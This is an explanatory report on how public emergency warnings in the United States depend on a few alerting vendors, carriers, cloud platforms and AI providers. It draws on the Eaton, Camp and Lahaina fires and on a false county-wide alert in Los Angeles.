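# Emergency information systems that depend on a few AI and platform providers

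## How does a warning reach the public?

Public authorities use emergency warning systems to tell people about a fire, flood, storm or other danger and what to do about it. The authorities decide when to warn and whom, but private companies handle much of the delivery. Companies sell officials the software for writing alerts, rent out the computers that run it, and own the phone networks and most broadcasting stations. They also operate the social networks, search engines and map apps where people look for more detail. People can now also turn to AI assistants, which use large language models to answer questions in ordinary language. Some of these firms supply many authorities, so a fault or a business decision at one firm can affect warnings in many places.

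A warning reaches the public through a series of steps called the warning chain. Someone detects the danger, an official decides to warn, staff write the message, software sends it, networks deliver it, and the recipient checks it before acting. Different organisations run these steps, and a delay at an early step delays all the later ones.

### One evacuation order in Los Angeles County

The Eaton Fire broke out in the mountains above Altadena, a community in Los Angeles County, on the evening of 7 January 2025. Within hours the county ordered evacuations as far west as Lake Avenue, which runs north to south through the community. The order for the neighbourhoods west of it went out at 3:25 the next morning. In the county's *Investigation Report of the Eaton Fire Evacuation Alerts* (2026), the consultancy Citygate reconstructed how that happened.

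Detection was poor that night because high winds had grounded all aircraft and commanders could not see the fire from above. At 2:18 a.m. a fire department chief at the command post overheard radio traffic that the fire was running both east and west in the mountains, and recognised at once that areas west of Lake Avenue needed orders. The chief and a representative of the county's Office of Emergency Management, who was also there, chose from zones that planners had drawn before the fire in software from Genasys, a company that sells authorities tools for writing and sending alerts. At about 3:00 a.m. the representative relayed the list to colleagues in the county's emergency operations centre, who prepared the messages in Genasys and sent them 25 minutes later. The order covered 13 zones, 12 of them in Altadena and one at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory.

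Phone messages alone did not get everyone out. Sheriff's deputies and firefighters had been moving people out in person all night, and at 4:00 a.m. they began evacuating a retirement community two blocks west of Lake Avenue. That took several hours because many residents had limited mobility and had to come down flights of stairs.

The alert went out 67 minutes after the radio traffic. About 40 of those minutes went to choosing zones and passing the list along, and the rest to preparing and sending the alert. The time spent on preparing and sending was normal for the county then. *Five lessons from the Los Angeles wildfire report on emergency alerts*, in the International Fire and Safety Journal, reports that issuing an order took 20 to 30 minutes, compared with up to 60 under the previous system. Staff were new to the tool. OPB's *LA County response to deadly fires slowed by lack of resources*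 (2025) reports that the county had signed an expanded contract with Genasys only that November, and that four employees had trained on the software when the fires began.

It is disputed whether someone should have made the decision earlier. In a previous review for Los Angeles County, the consultancy McChrystal Group recorded that fire staff in the field remembered suggesting shortly before midnight that orders go out for all the Altadena foothills, but commanders did not remember this. Citygate found that the calls and texts it could verify from that hour concerned Sierra Madre, to the east, and cleared the commanders of holding back the order. A May 2026 amendment to McChrystal Group's *After-Action Review of Alert Notification Systems and Evacuation Policies* (2026) revisits the same exchange. Citygate's conclusion should be treated with some caution because the fire department whose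 timing it judged had requested the investigation. In either account, the disputed hours came before anyone opened the alerting software.

The county has since changed the decision step. When the fire department orders one zone to leave, it now also puts neighbouring zones under an evacuation warning, as the county's chief executive, Nicchitta (2026), reported in *Implementing After Action Report Recommendations*. Emergency staff also practise with Genasys every month.

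### From the authority's software to phones, radios and televisions

A county's software has to go through the Integrated Public Alert and Warning System (IPAWS), a gateway run by the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), to reach every phone in an area. The Congressional Research Service (2025), in *The Integrated Public Alert and Warning System (IPAWS)*, traces the system to an order that President George W. Bush signed in 2006. In 2005, state and local officials in Louisiana, Mississippi and Alabama did not use the broadcast alert system before Hurricane Katrina made landfall. At the time, each alerting channel had its own procedure. IPAWS lets an official send one message through several channels at once.

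FEMA charges authorities nothing for IPAWS, but each must apply for permission and obtain approved software, usually from a vendor. Close to 2,000 authorities had registered by mid-2025, according to Communications Daily's *Debate arises over budget cuts effect on federal emergency alert systems* (2025). Eddie Bertola, a consultant who trains alert writers, told the publication that nobody knows how many of them feel confident using the system. A 2020 federal audit cited by the Congressional Research Service found that 70 percent of the population lived under a local authority with access. Elsewhere, a local official may have to ask the state to send the alert, which takes time.

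The software sends a file in the Common Alerting Protocol (CAP), an open data format that many systems can read. A CAP file holds the type of event, the area and the alert's expiry time, and can also carry translations, links, images or audio. The National Academies' *Current Alert and Warning Systems and Their Characteristics* describes a hypothetical flood in Boulder County, Colorado. Sensors in a creek show the water rising fast, and the National Weather Service issues a flash flood warning for a polygon on the map. The local emergency coordinator then writes an alert and submits it as a CAP message. IPAWS authenticates the sender, checks the format and passes the message to the channels the coordinator has chosen.

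Wireless Emergency Alerts (WEA) carry warnings to mobile phones. Carriers receive the CAP message from IPAWS and usually transmit it by cell broadcast, in which a tower sends the message once and every compatible phone in range receives it, whereas an ordinary text goes to one number at a time. Cell broadcast also uses a data channel separate from calls and texts, so heavy call traffic does not block it. People don't have to sign up, and the carrier doesn't need a list of who is in the area, so visitors get the alert as well as residents.

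The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates phone and broadcast alerts, and its *Modernization of the Nation’s Alerting Systems* (2026) sets out the current limits. A message can have up to 360 characters, with a version of up to 90 for older networks. Carriers must cover the whole target area and overshoot it by no more than a tenth of a mile, though the rule is looser for old equipment and for phones with location services switched off. Carriers differ in how often they repeat an alert. In letters to the FCC about a 2021 test, AT&T described repeating messages every 60 seconds, T-Mobile every four or five minutes for a set number of times, and Verizon once, after a minute. A driver who enters the danger area ten minutes late may therefore get the alert on one network and miss it on another. The FCC has proposed requiring carriers to keep sending the alert to people who enter the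 area until the emergency ends.

Radio and television stations broadcast Emergency Alert System messages, which reach them by two routes. Stations fetch CAP messages from IPAWS over the internet, and they also monitor one another's broadcasts. When a station hears the coded tones of an alert for its area, it rebroadcasts the alert for the next station to pick up, forming a daisy chain. This older route needs no internet connection, but its location codes cannot specify an area smaller than part of a county, whereas a CAP polygon can cover just a few streets. Broadcasters must carry messages from the President, and most voluntarily carry state and local alerts too.

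Unlike the others, NOAA Weather Radio runs on a network the government owns. The National Weather Service broadcasts on it around the clock from more than 1,000 transmitters. Listeners need a special receiver, which they can set to sound only for warnings in their own area. The Weather Service can also use the network to send warnings to the Emergency Alert System.

Many counties, universities and employers also run opt-in notification services, which call, text or email people who have registered or whose numbers they hold. Officials like these services because they can tailor the message and choose who receives it, but the Congressional Research Service notes that many people never sign up.

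Officials who send an alert do not always know what arrived. On 7 January 2025, as the Palisades Fire burned elsewhere in the county, an emergency official emailed Genasys, the county's vendor, in frustration because the map showed two target zones but PBS Warn, a public-television feed of wireless alerts, showed a single launch. In another exchange, the company's customer manager asked whether residents were complaining that they had received nothing. Both messages appear in 6abc's *Newly released emails shed new light on emergency alerts confusion*. During the fire, the county and its vendor were trying to work out what had gone through by checking monitoring feeds and asking about complaints.

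In the United Kingdom, central government runs a single system that sends emergency alerts for the whole country. The service, called Emergency Alerts, started in 2023 and also uses cell broadcast, so people do not need to sign up. During Storm Darragh in December 2024, it alerted about three million people in Wales and south-west England. Local bodies do not each have to buy software and train staff to reach phones, as American counties do, but every alert in the country relies on that one system.

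### Channels that push and channels people must seek out

A push channel delivers a message to everyone in an area without their asking. Wireless Emergency Alerts (WEA) come closest to this, although people can turn off all except national alerts. The Emergency Alert System interrupts radio and television broadcasts, so it reaches anyone listening or watching. Other channels reach only people who have signed up, followed an account or asked for information.

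| Channel | Who runs the last link | What the recipient needs |
|---|---|---|
| Wireless Emergency Alerts | Mobile carriers | A compatible phone, switched on, near a working tower |
| Emergency Alert System | Broadcasters, cable and satellite companies | A radio or television that is on |
| NOAA Weather Radio | National Weather Service | A special receiver |
| Opt-in notification service | Local authority and its alerting vendor | Registration, or a number on file |
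| Social networks, map and weather apps | Platforms | An app or account, and a data connection |
| AI assistants | AI companies | A question to ask, and a data connection |

The difference matters most at an hour like 3:25 a.m., when people are asleep and won't open a map app. A wireless alert has its own tone, which overrides the phone's ringer volume and can wake someone who had no idea that anything was wrong.

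Broadcast warnings are losing some of their audience. The Congressional Research Service cites a finding that 51 percent of consumers aged 18 to 34 mainly use digital media and streaming, and streaming services are not required to show Emergency Alert System messages. As a result, warnings rely more on phones to reach the public.

### Why people check before they leave

Few people leave as soon as they get an evacuation order. They first look outside, call a relative or turn on the news. FEMA's *Use of Duplicative Outlets for Message Dissemination*, guidance for planners, advises authorities to use several channels at once, partly because people often want to confirm the danger before they act, and a second source that agrees with the first can convince them.

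Short alerts add to people's need for more information. The National Academies reported in *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018) that researchers had found 90 characters, then the limit for a wireless alert, too few to prompt a quick response. The current limit of 360 leaves room for an instruction and a link, but little room to say which streets are affected or which roads are open. The same report described people reposting wireless alerts on social media and a community radio station reading out information it had found on Facebook. Platforms, meaning commercial services such as social networks, search engines and phone operating systems, enter the warning chain here, mostly after people receive the official message and before they act on it.

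When people check a warning, what they find can keep them at home as well as get them moving. During the Eaton Fire, the phrase "The fire is moving east" spread on social media. McChrystal Group reported that it made some Altadena residents, including people west of Lake Avenue, reluctant to leave. The fire did spread east at first, and crews were still reporting an eastward push at 12:54 a.m. A few hours later the phrase was dangerously out of date, and readers had no easy way to tell when the original observation was made.

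AI assistants raise the same difficulty. An assistant composes its own answer instead of showing a post with an author and usually a time, as a social network does. Whether that answer reflects an order issued ten minutes ago depends on what data the model has. Supplying a model with current data, such as live alerts, is known as grounding. FEMA posts every public IPAWS alert to an online feed, which internet companies can use once they have signed an agreement with the agency. In 2018, the National Academies expected that devices such as Amazon's Alexa would soon deliver alerts, which would have made them another push channel. If an assistant instead waits for a question, its user has to suspect danger first.

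### Outages, withdrawals and shared dependencies

In the Los Angeles fires of January 2025, evacuation notices reached fewer people because of power cuts and failed cell towers, the International Fire and Safety Journal reported. Cell broadcast works well on a crowded network, but a tower that is down can't transmit it.

A withdrawal occurs when a provider deliberately ends or restricts service, by its own choice or on a government's order. For instance, carriers take part in WEA voluntarily, and one that chose to stop would have to tell its subscribers. Their phones would otherwise work normally, so anyone who overlooked the notice might discover the change only by missing an alert. Unlike an outage, which engineers can repair, a withdrawal lasts until someone reverses the decision or the authority finds another way to reach people.

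Several channels can also fail together if they all rely on the same component, known as a shared dependency. IPAWS is one such component, and it has relied on Amazon's commercial cloud since FEMA moved the gateway there in 2021. FEMA's parent department, cited by the Congressional Research Service, says the system has been available markedly more of the time since then, so the move probably made everyday outages rarer. It also means that a serious fault at Amazon could cause a common-cause failure, cutting off wireless alerts and the internet route to broadcasters at the same time.

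Some routes would still work without IPAWS. Weather Radio has its own transmitters, and stations can relay warnings to one another in a daisy chain. FEMA can also reach designated stations directly from its operations centres, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Emergency Alert System*. High-power AM stations of this kind can cover 90 percent of the US population, according to *FEMA conducts nationwide emergency alert test* (Skinner, 2026). These routes suit a message for a whole state or county, but the old broadcast codes cannot single out smaller areas such as the 13 zones named in the order of 8 January 2025, some of them a few blocks across.

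## How many companies does the chain depend on?

The number of companies varies by layer of the warning chain. An American county can choose among more than two dozen alerting vendors. Whichever vendor it picks, its wireless alerts pass through one federal gateway, which runs on Amazon's computers, and then travel mostly over three carriers' networks to phones that run software from Apple or Google.

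### Alerting vendors

FEMA's *Demonstrated IPAWS Capabilities* (2022) lists 28 providers of alerting software, including Everbridge, Genasys, Rave Mobile Safety and OnSolve, which makes CodeRED. The listed vendors had volunteered to show FEMA that their products worked with the IPAWS gateway. FEMA did not endorse any of them and gave no market shares. The list shows roughly how much choice authorities had in March 2022, but not how many counties relied on each product.

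The vendors' published figures are hard to compare. OnSolve says in an undated sales brochure, *You Have Options for Your Emergency Mass Notification System*, that CodeRED has more than 10,000 customers and that over 20 states chose it as their statewide system. Rave served about 10,000 schools and universities, local government agencies and healthcare facilities, according to Kuykendall (2022) in *Rave Mobile Safety Acquired by Motorola Solutions*. Everbridge (2026) says its public-warning technology protects more than 800 million people worldwide.

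Nobody can work out market shares from these numbers. A "customer" may be a state of several million people or a single college, and the same resident may be covered by a state contract with one vendor and a county contract with another. Everbridge's figure appears to count everyone who lives where a government uses its technology, whether or not they have ever received an alert. All three figures also come from companies with a commercial interest or from coverage of a sale.

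Mergers have reduced the number of companies that own the products. In December 2022 Motorola Solutions (2022), which makes police and fire radios, announced that it had bought Rave. FEMA had listed the two as separate vendors that March. In July 2024 GardaWorld (2024), a Montreal security company, completed its purchase of OnSolve and combined it with Crisis24, its risk-management business. That deal gave CodeRED a new owner but, unlike Motorola's, did not combine two alerting vendors on FEMA's list.

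A merger may not change anything for a county at first, because the software and the contract can continue under the new owner. Counties have less choice later if the new owner retires one of two overlapping products or moves both onto the same servers. Watch Duty, the nonprofit behind a popular fire-tracking app, complains in its *2025 Annual Report* (2026) that private equity firms are entering the market, raising prices and limiting product development. It gives no price data to support this, and it sells its own professional service to fire departments and utilities, so the complaint needs better evidence.

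One company can also supply several parts of a state's emergency system without dominating the market for any of them. According to Motorola Solutions, Arizona was already using the company's radio network, 911 call-handling software, and dispatch and records system when it chose the company's Rave Alert for statewide notifications. Because these products are separate, a crash in one would not necessarily stop the others. But a contract dispute or a break-in at the company could affect all of them, and a table of alerting vendors' market shares would not show that risk.

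### Carriers and phone software

Reliable figures exist for the mobile carriers. In July 2025 Americans had about 335 million mobile subscriptions, and AT&T, Verizon and T-Mobile accounted for over 90 percent of them. The Department of Justice gave these figures that month when it closed an investigation into T-Mobile's takeover of a smaller rival, UScellular.

FCC's *Emergency Alert System; Wireless Emergency Alerts* (2023) put the number of carriers participating in wireless alerts at 76. If the big three have over 90 percent of subscriptions, the other 73 carriers have fewer than 34 million between them. All three large carriers and 18 others had chosen to participate only "in part", which means the service may be missing in some places or on some devices, so a subscription with a participating carrier does not guarantee an alert.

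National shares are also a poor guide to coverage in a particular valley. One carrier may have the only usable signal there, and it may be a small one. Where several carriers offer coverage, they often rent space on the same tower or lease the same fibre line, so a fire that burns through the line can cut off service from all of them.

Once the signal arrives, the phone's operating system displays the alert, plays the tone and provides the menu where people can turn most alerts off. Nearly every smartphone in the United States runs Apple's iOS or Google's Android, so a fault in how either one handled alerts could affect a large part of the population at once.

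Apple and Google also deliver the notifications that apps send. An app normally cannot wake an iPhone by itself, so its maker sends each notification to Apple, which passes it to the phone. Google runs a similar service for most Android phones. Weather, county and news apps from unrelated companies therefore depend on the same two services. Apple also decides which apps may sound an alarm on a silenced iPhone. Wireless Emergency Alerts arrive by cell broadcast instead, but the phone's operating system still has to display them.

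### One gateway and the cloud beneath it

IPAWS has run since 2021 on AWS GovCloud, a part of Amazon's cloud set aside for government work, according to a public FEMA contract notice. Mark Lucero, the gateway's engineering chief, said in a webinar that year that FEMA made the move for more redundancy, faster processing and lower cost, Radio World reported.

The move showed that Amazon is only one of several companies that have to work together for the gateway to run. *IPAWS OPEN 4.0 Recap* (Lucero, 2021) lists four launch dates. FEMA postponed the first, 1 March, because too few carriers had connected to the new system. The second attempt, on 30 March, failed because of a problem with redirecting traffic involving Akamai, a company that routes and speeds up internet traffic. This delayed the next attempt by a week, and FEMA stopped that one because some wireless alerts lacked their digital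 signatures. The switch succeeded at 2:51 a.m. on 13 April.

The software that counties use usually also runs on someone else's computers. Washington Military Department's *Emergency Notification Systems (ENS)* (2022), guidance for officials in Washington State, explains that the local authority leases the program, which runs on the vendor's servers, and that staff need an internet connection to use it. A county whose building has power but no internet therefore can't log in.

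The vendor may in turn rent its servers from a cloud company. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the largest, but their market shares are a poor guide to how much warning systems depend on each, since most cloud revenue comes from ordinary businesses such as shops, banks and streaming services. A more useful figure would be the number of alerting products that run on each cloud, preferably by region, but FEMA's vendor list doesn't include this information.

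Canada has handed more of this work to a private company. Pelmorex, which owns The Weather Network television channel, runs the national system that collects alerts from government agencies and distributes them to broadcasters and carriers. The Canadian broadcasting regulator made this job a condition of the channel's licence. Both countries rely on a single gateway, but the American government runs its gateway itself, on rented computers. A budget cut could weaken the American system, IPAWS. If Pelmorex were sold, failed financially or got into a dispute over its licence, it would be unclear who would run the Canadian system next.

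### Social networks and specialist apps

A few companies own the social networks that people are likely to check after a warning. Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and Google owns YouTube. X, TikTok and the neighbourhood network Nextdoor belong to other companies. A fire department that posts the same update to Facebook and Instagram depends on Meta for both.

Officials have good reasons to post on social media. CISA's *Essentials of Alerts, Warnings, & Notifications* (2020), a guide from the US cybersecurity agency, notes that social media posts face fewer limits on length and style than official alerts do, and can fill in detail. It adds that private alerting sources are sometimes faster and better targeted. The drawback is that rumours and unrelated posts can bury useful updates. John Mills, who founded Watch Duty, found this when he relied during fires on volunteers who listened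 to emergency radio and posted what they heard on social media, according to KPBS's *Watch Duty, the fire tracking app used by millions, expands* (2026).

Mills recruited some of those volunteers to build Watch Duty, an app devoted to fires. It had 16.8 million users in 2025, and KPBS reported a total of more than 20 million by June 2026. The app has covered wildfires in all 50 states since December 2025 and added floods in 2026. The organisation is small for that audience, with 48 paid staff and 292 volunteers at the end of 2025. Most of the volunteers and 26 of the staff monitor radio traffic, cameras and official announcements, and a person writes every alert.

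Watch Duty gives people a partly independent check on official orders. Its reporters listen to fire crews on the radio and may learn that a fire is moving before an evacuation order goes out. But its flood maps use data from the National Weather Service and other federal agencies, so if a river gauge fails or a forecast office misses a storm, the app may have the same gap as the official warning. Mills told KPBS that the app does not replace these agencies and that its users should still sign up for local alerts.

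Emergency workers and residents increasingly use the same apps. Watch Duty counted 24,099 professional memberships at the end of 2025, up from 3,500 a year earlier, among fire services, power and water companies and others. A shared app can help everyone work from the same information, but an error in it could mislead both a resident and the official the resident might have called to check that information.

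### AI model providers

OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI make large language models and offer assistants based on them. People can ask these assistants about a fire directly, but they may also use one of the models without knowing it, inside a product with another name.

California's state firefighting agency, Cal Fire, has a chatbot on its website that answers questions about active fires and how to prepare for them. Citibot, a South Carolina company that sells chatbots to local governments across the country, built it. The Markup's *California's fire protection agency made an AI chatbot* names Citibot but not the company whose model produces the answers. Residents see Cal Fire as the source, but the agency contracts with Citibot, which may depend on a model company that the contract doesn't mention. If many small chatbot firms rent the same model, dozens of public bodies could depend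 on it while buying from different suppliers.

Watch Duty uses AI earlier in the chain, to look for smoke in images and extract information from officials' emails and PDF files. A team of Google fellows was also developing a tool to transcribe radio traffic. People still write the alerts, so losing one of these tools would probably slow the reporters down rather than stop them. The delay would depend on whether there were enough staff to go back to listening and reading for themselves.

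The general popularity of AI assistants does not show AI models' market shares in emergency information. A county's chatbot adds little to its model provider's total usage, even if every resident under an evacuation order relies on it for an hour.

### General use and use in a disaster

*DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026) reported that OpenAI had 1.2 billion weekly users, counting people who use its products for any purpose. That is roughly how many people could ask an OpenAI product a question during a flood if their phones worked, but the figure doesn't measure how many would think to ask or would believe the answer.

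Everyday use of social networks may also be a poor guide to how people use them in a disaster. Someone who opens Facebook every day may turn to the television when a hurricane approaches, while a person who rarely uses it may join a neighbourhood group that night to ask which roads are open. The Congressional Research Service quotes a finding that 51 percent of younger adults mainly use digital media and streaming, but this too describes ordinary habits. To measure behaviour in a disaster, researchers would have to ask people recently under a warning what they opened, in what order, and whether it changed what they did. They would also need to separate people who saw a relative's post by chance from those who looked for official information.

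Records from an app come closer to this because they capture what people did rather than what they remember doing. KPBS reported that more than 2.5 million people used Watch Duty to follow the fires in Los Angeles County in the week of 7 January 2025. The county has about ten million residents, so this is good evidence that a specialist app can become a main source of information within days.

That figure doesn't measure the share of residents who used the app to decide whether to leave. Watch Duty's own report gives a much higher figure, 8 million users as the fires spread, but doesn't state the period or area it covers. Users included emergency workers and people elsewhere who were watching over friends and family. A daughter in Chicago counts as one user, just as her father in Altadena would. Her use matters too, because she may be the reason he leaves, but it isn't evidence that he had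 the app.

The Watch Duty figures also can't stand in for figures on AI assistants, because Watch Duty sends notifications and shows a map that people can take in at a glance, while an assistant usually responds only when asked. The 1.2 billion figure is not evidence that assistants are already a main source of disaster information, or that few people use them that way.

### Why counting vendors misleads

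Vendor concentration, meaning how many customers rely on one company, is easy to confuse with shared dependency. A market with many vendors can still have a serious shared dependency if many of those vendors rely on the same provider.

Suppose four neighbouring counties each buy alerting software from a different vendor. The vendors for Ash and Birch Counties run their products on Cloud One, and those for Cedar and Dogwood Counties use Cloud Two. All four products send the text of each alert to the same AI model for translation into Spanish. The region looks well protected if we count only the vendors, since each has a quarter of the market.

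| What fails | Counties affected | What they lose |
|---|---|---|
| One vendor's software | One | Sending alerts through that product |
| Cloud One | Ash and Birch | Sending alerts through either product |
| Cloud Two | Cedar and Dogwood | Sending alerts through either product |
| The AI model | All four | Automatic translation, and possibly sending as well |

The last row depends on a design choice. If the software lets staff send the English text while the translation is unavailable, English speakers get their warning on time and Spanish speakers have to wait for a human translator. If the software requires a finished translation first, nobody gets the warning. Counting vendors, clouds or models would not reveal this difference, but an official could find it by switching off the translation feature during a drill.

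Suppose Ash County buys Birch County's product as a backup. The county now has two vendors, but both products stop when Cloud One does. Cedar County's product would have been a better choice, although it uses the same model for translation.

Overlap can be just as hard to see in real systems. In its annual report, Watch Duty thanks Google, Fastly, Heroku, Amazon and Mapbox, among other cloud providers, for helping it cope with the traffic in January 2025. Heroku, a service for running apps, is itself built on Amazon's cloud, so a serious fault at Amazon could disable two of these five providers.

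Two services can also use the same company without always failing together. IPAWS and Watch Duty both use Amazon, but Amazon keeps GovCloud separate from the data centres that serve ordinary customers, and many faults in one would leave the other running. Officials need to find out from their vendors which data centres, login systems and network connections two services share before they can tell whether the second would keep working if the first failed.

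### What large providers offer

Small counties gain the most from large suppliers. The Congressional Research Service notes that some cannot afford the software and staff they need to use IPAWS. Software prices vary with the population covered, the number of staff accounts, the length of the contract and extra features. Federal grants often help with the purchase, but some local governments struggle to keep paying once the grant ends. A county with one emergency manager cannot write its own alerting software or keep someone on call to repair a server overnight. Leasing a product lets it share those costs with thousands of other customers.

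Security is also expensive, and a large vendor can spread the cost across its customers. Motorola says Rave Alert is authorised under FedRAMP, the federal programme that assesses the security of cloud services. A county can use that assessment instead of paying for its own. The county still has to protect its passwords and decide who may send an alert, and authorisation doesn't rule out a successful attack. A vendor with thousands of customers is also a more attractive target than a server run by one county.

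Large cloud providers suit emergency information services, which people hardly use for months and then all use at once. Watch Duty reports that it handled 100,000 requests a second during the Los Angeles fires with a small team of engineers and never went down. It says it cost 39 cents per user to run in 2025, and credits rented computing, free open-source software and its volunteers. These are the organisation's own figures, but the reasoning behind them is sound, because a nonprofit that owned enough machines for its busiest week would leave most of them idle for the rest of the year.

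Having only a few companies involved can also make the whole system easier to improve. When regulators want wireless alerts to carry a new feature, they can reach most of the public by getting agreement from three carriers and two makers of phone software. The 2021 move to the cloud still took a lot of coordination. Lucero reported that connecting outside networks to the new gateway took four times as long as planned, because of scheduling, paperwork, some redesign and a holiday freeze on changes. Twenty-two vendors also took part in testing. With many more gateways and carriers, the same move would have required more connections and more software testing.

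These advantages are strongest on ordinary days and in disasters that leave the big providers working. A county can get them without putting every channel on the same provider. A weather radio, for example, works without a phone carrier, app store or cloud account. Chad Berginnis, who heads an association of floodplain managers, told KPBS that an inexpensive one can fill in when other systems fail.

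## What did recent wildfires, hurricanes and floods show?

People missed warnings in recent disasters mainly because a company's system went wrong, a fire or storm cut networks and power, residents had never registered, or officials decided late or not at all. Most disasters involved more than one of these causes. Timing helps to separate them, because a network outage cannot explain why people missed warnings before it began.

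### Paradise, 2018

The Camp Fire killed 85 people in and around Paradise, a town of 26,000 in Butte County, California, on 8 November 2018. After a fire in 2008, town officials had held public meetings, practised sending alerts and run evacuation simulations to prepare for another. The county had bought CodeRED, an opt-in notification service, in 2017, and FEMA had approved it to send wireless alerts through IPAWS.

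According to *Paradise Revisited* (Graham, 2026), a utility worker reported the fire by radio at about 6:20 a.m., when it was some seven miles from Paradise. The fire reached the town at 7:44. County officials began sending evacuation warnings and orders through CodeRED 13 minutes later, at 7:57.

Few residents got the CodeRED alerts. Only about a third had registered, and up to 60 percent of the alerts to registered users failed to connect, according to a newspaper investigation that Graham cites. Some phones were off or silenced, and some numbers were out of date. The registration and failure rates suggest that CodeRED may have reached as little as 13 percent of the town, though the true share was probably higher because a resident with several registered numbers needed only one message to get through.

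Burned towers and cables later cut off AT&T and Verizon service for some residents at about 10:15, more than two hours after the first alerts, although parts of the town had never had a strong signal. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that reconstructed the fire, attributed the low rate of digital notification to the opt-in system and the many calls that failed to connect.

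Residents would not have had to register to receive a Wireless Emergency Alert. In *Ring the Alarm*, the journalist Colleen Hagerty reports that officials decided against sending one because they feared that too many people would leave at once. Colette Curtis, the town's recovery director, told her that an "over-evacuation" in a previous fire had caused traffic jams. Graham is less sure of the reason and suggests that technical difficulties and burned towers may also have contributed. Curtis's account is more specific, but it doesn't rule out those other causes.

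The fear was reasonable at the time. Carriers did not yet have to keep wireless alerts within a tenth of a mile of the target area, so a message meant for a few neighbourhoods could also have led people in others to leave by the same roads. Curtis said the town now thinks it should give people the information and let them choose.

Many residents learned of the fire from neighbours knocking on doors or police officers driving around with loudspeakers. The town and county posted updates on Facebook and Twitter, but the posts lagged behind the fire's spread and sometimes contradicted other alerts. Of the 85 people who died, more than three-quarters were over 65 or had disabilities, and 73 were found in their homes. Some might have needed help to leave even if an alert had reached them.

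Butte County later replaced CodeRED with Rave, which Graham describes as more reliable and able to send alerts in more languages. But residents had to register again, and by January 2026 Rave had only about a quarter as many registered users as CodeRED once had. Some of the drop may be due to people moving away after the fire. Still, it suggests that changing companies can leave a county reaching fewer people, even when the new software is better.

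In July 2024, another Butte County fire, the Park Fire, reached Cohasset, a mountain community with one road out and unreliable mobile service. Residents had set up their own radio network to share emergency information. Evacuees told Hagerty that the escape was messy and terrifying, and the fire destroyed more than 500 structures, but nobody died. Maggie Krehbiel, who helped create the network, credited it and the county's radio dispatches with saving lives. She had also received warnings on her phone, so radio alone doesn't explain why everyone survived.

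### Maui, 2023

The fire that destroyed much of Lahaina, on the Hawaiian island of Maui, killed about 100 people on 8 August 2023. Maui has outdoor warning sirens, which work without a phone or registration, but officials did not sound them. They said afterwards that residents might have misunderstood the sirens and moved further into danger. People in Hawaii associate the sirens with tsunamis and know to head for high ground, which in Lahaina would have meant going towards the fire.

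That was a real risk, but without the sirens officials had to rely more on phones, and mobile service failed. Hagerty reports that Maui County later sued four carriers, alleging that they had not told officials about their outages and that emergency managers would have tried other ways to warn people if they had known.

The allegation is plausible, because an official who thinks phones are working has less reason to try something riskier. But the county making it faced claims over its own conduct. The officials' stated objection to the sirens would have applied whether or not phones worked, so better information from the carriers might not have changed their decision.

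### Los Angeles, 2025: the late order

By 12:07 a.m. during the Eaton Fire, officials had ordered dozens of neighbourhoods to leave, all of them east of Altadena's Lake Avenue, according to a timeline published by Fortune (2025). LAist reported that 18 of the 19 people who died were west of the avenue. *Wildfire Evacuation Analysis Using Facebook Data* (2026), which counts 17 deaths, places 15 of them in the area that got its first evacuation order at 3:25 a.m.

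Investigators and reporters disagree about whether the order was late. Citygate cleared the commanders of delay and found that the main fire front crossed Lake Avenue at about 5:13 a.m., nearly two hours after the order, according to Los Angeles County Fire Department's *County of Los Angeles Fire Department Releases Independent Investigation Findings* (2026). But the Los Angeles Times reported radio calls from 10:22 p.m. onwards about fire spreading west towards the avenue, and signs of flames in west Altadena just before 11 p.m.

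Both accounts can be right, because the wind carried embers far ahead of the main front. An order can go out well before the front arrives and still come four hours after the first flames. The front's position is a poor measure of whether the order was timely, because embers can set a resident's roof on fire before the front arrives. Commanders without aircraft may have had little else to go on, however. Castleman, Ellis and Toohey of the Los Angeles Times similarly wrote that the county's first review seemed to play down how early the fire threatened the area.

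In that review, McChrystal Group found "no single point of failure" in the county's response. Its presentation of the findings, *After Action Review of Alerts and Evacuations* (2025), describes contradictory policies on who could issue a warning or an order. The Office of Emergency Management had 37 full-time employees for a county of about ten million people, and the sheriff's department had more than 900 vacancies. Still, the county issued 209 evacuation notifications for the Palisades and Eaton fires, 119 of them orders. Its alerting system was working that week but did not warn every neighbourhood in time.

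The county had recently moved from CodeRED to Genasys software. McChrystal Group found a gap in the transition but said it did not appear to have caused significant problems during the fires, according to a summary by Los Angeles County (2025).

Some residents got no alert. The summary lists possible reasons, including poor mobile coverage in the mountains, downed power lines and heavy smoke that weakened signals. Another is that electricity companies had cut power to prevent their lines from starting fires, since these cuts can also shut down mobile towers. The reviewers wrote that these "may have been" the causes, so we don't know how many missed alerts each one explains.

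### A false alert to ten million people

The clearest failure of a company's system came on 9 January 2025. At 3:56 p.m., a wireless evacuation warning that Los Angeles County meant for people near the Kenneth Fire, a smaller blaze, went to the whole county.

*Congressman Robert Garcia Releases Oversight Report on Lessons From Kenneth Fire* (2025), from Garcia's office, explains how an alert meant for one area went to the whole county. The outline of the target area did not reach the wireless channel of IPAWS, which Genasys believes was due to a network disruption. Genasys's software did not tell county staff that the outline was missing or that the alert would therefore go county-wide. Staff cancelled the alert in under three minutes and sent a correction about 20 minutes later. The original message was also vague about the location, so people far from the fire could not easily tell that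 it was not meant for them.

Los Angeles County (2025) told Congress in a letter that Genasys could not reproduce the fault but traced it to one version of its user interface. The software now warns users before they send a county-wide alert. The county asked the state to send its wireless alerts from 10 January, and returned to Genasys on 30 January. The state used CodeRED, which the county had recently stopped using. This backup kept alerts going, but county staff had to agree on the area and wording of each alert with the state's warning centre before it went out.

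Phones also kept showing old alerts for days, even when none were active. In its letter, the county passed on an early explanation that towers had stored messages during power cuts and sent them once power returned. Garcia's office later rejected this and blamed network overload, long alert durations and the lack of unique message identifiers, which help a phone recognise an alert it has already shown. Garcia's report is the better evidence because it came later and drew on answers from Genasys, the county, FEMA and the FCC. If it is right, keeping the towers powered would not have prevented the repeats, because the fault lay in how the system handled messages.

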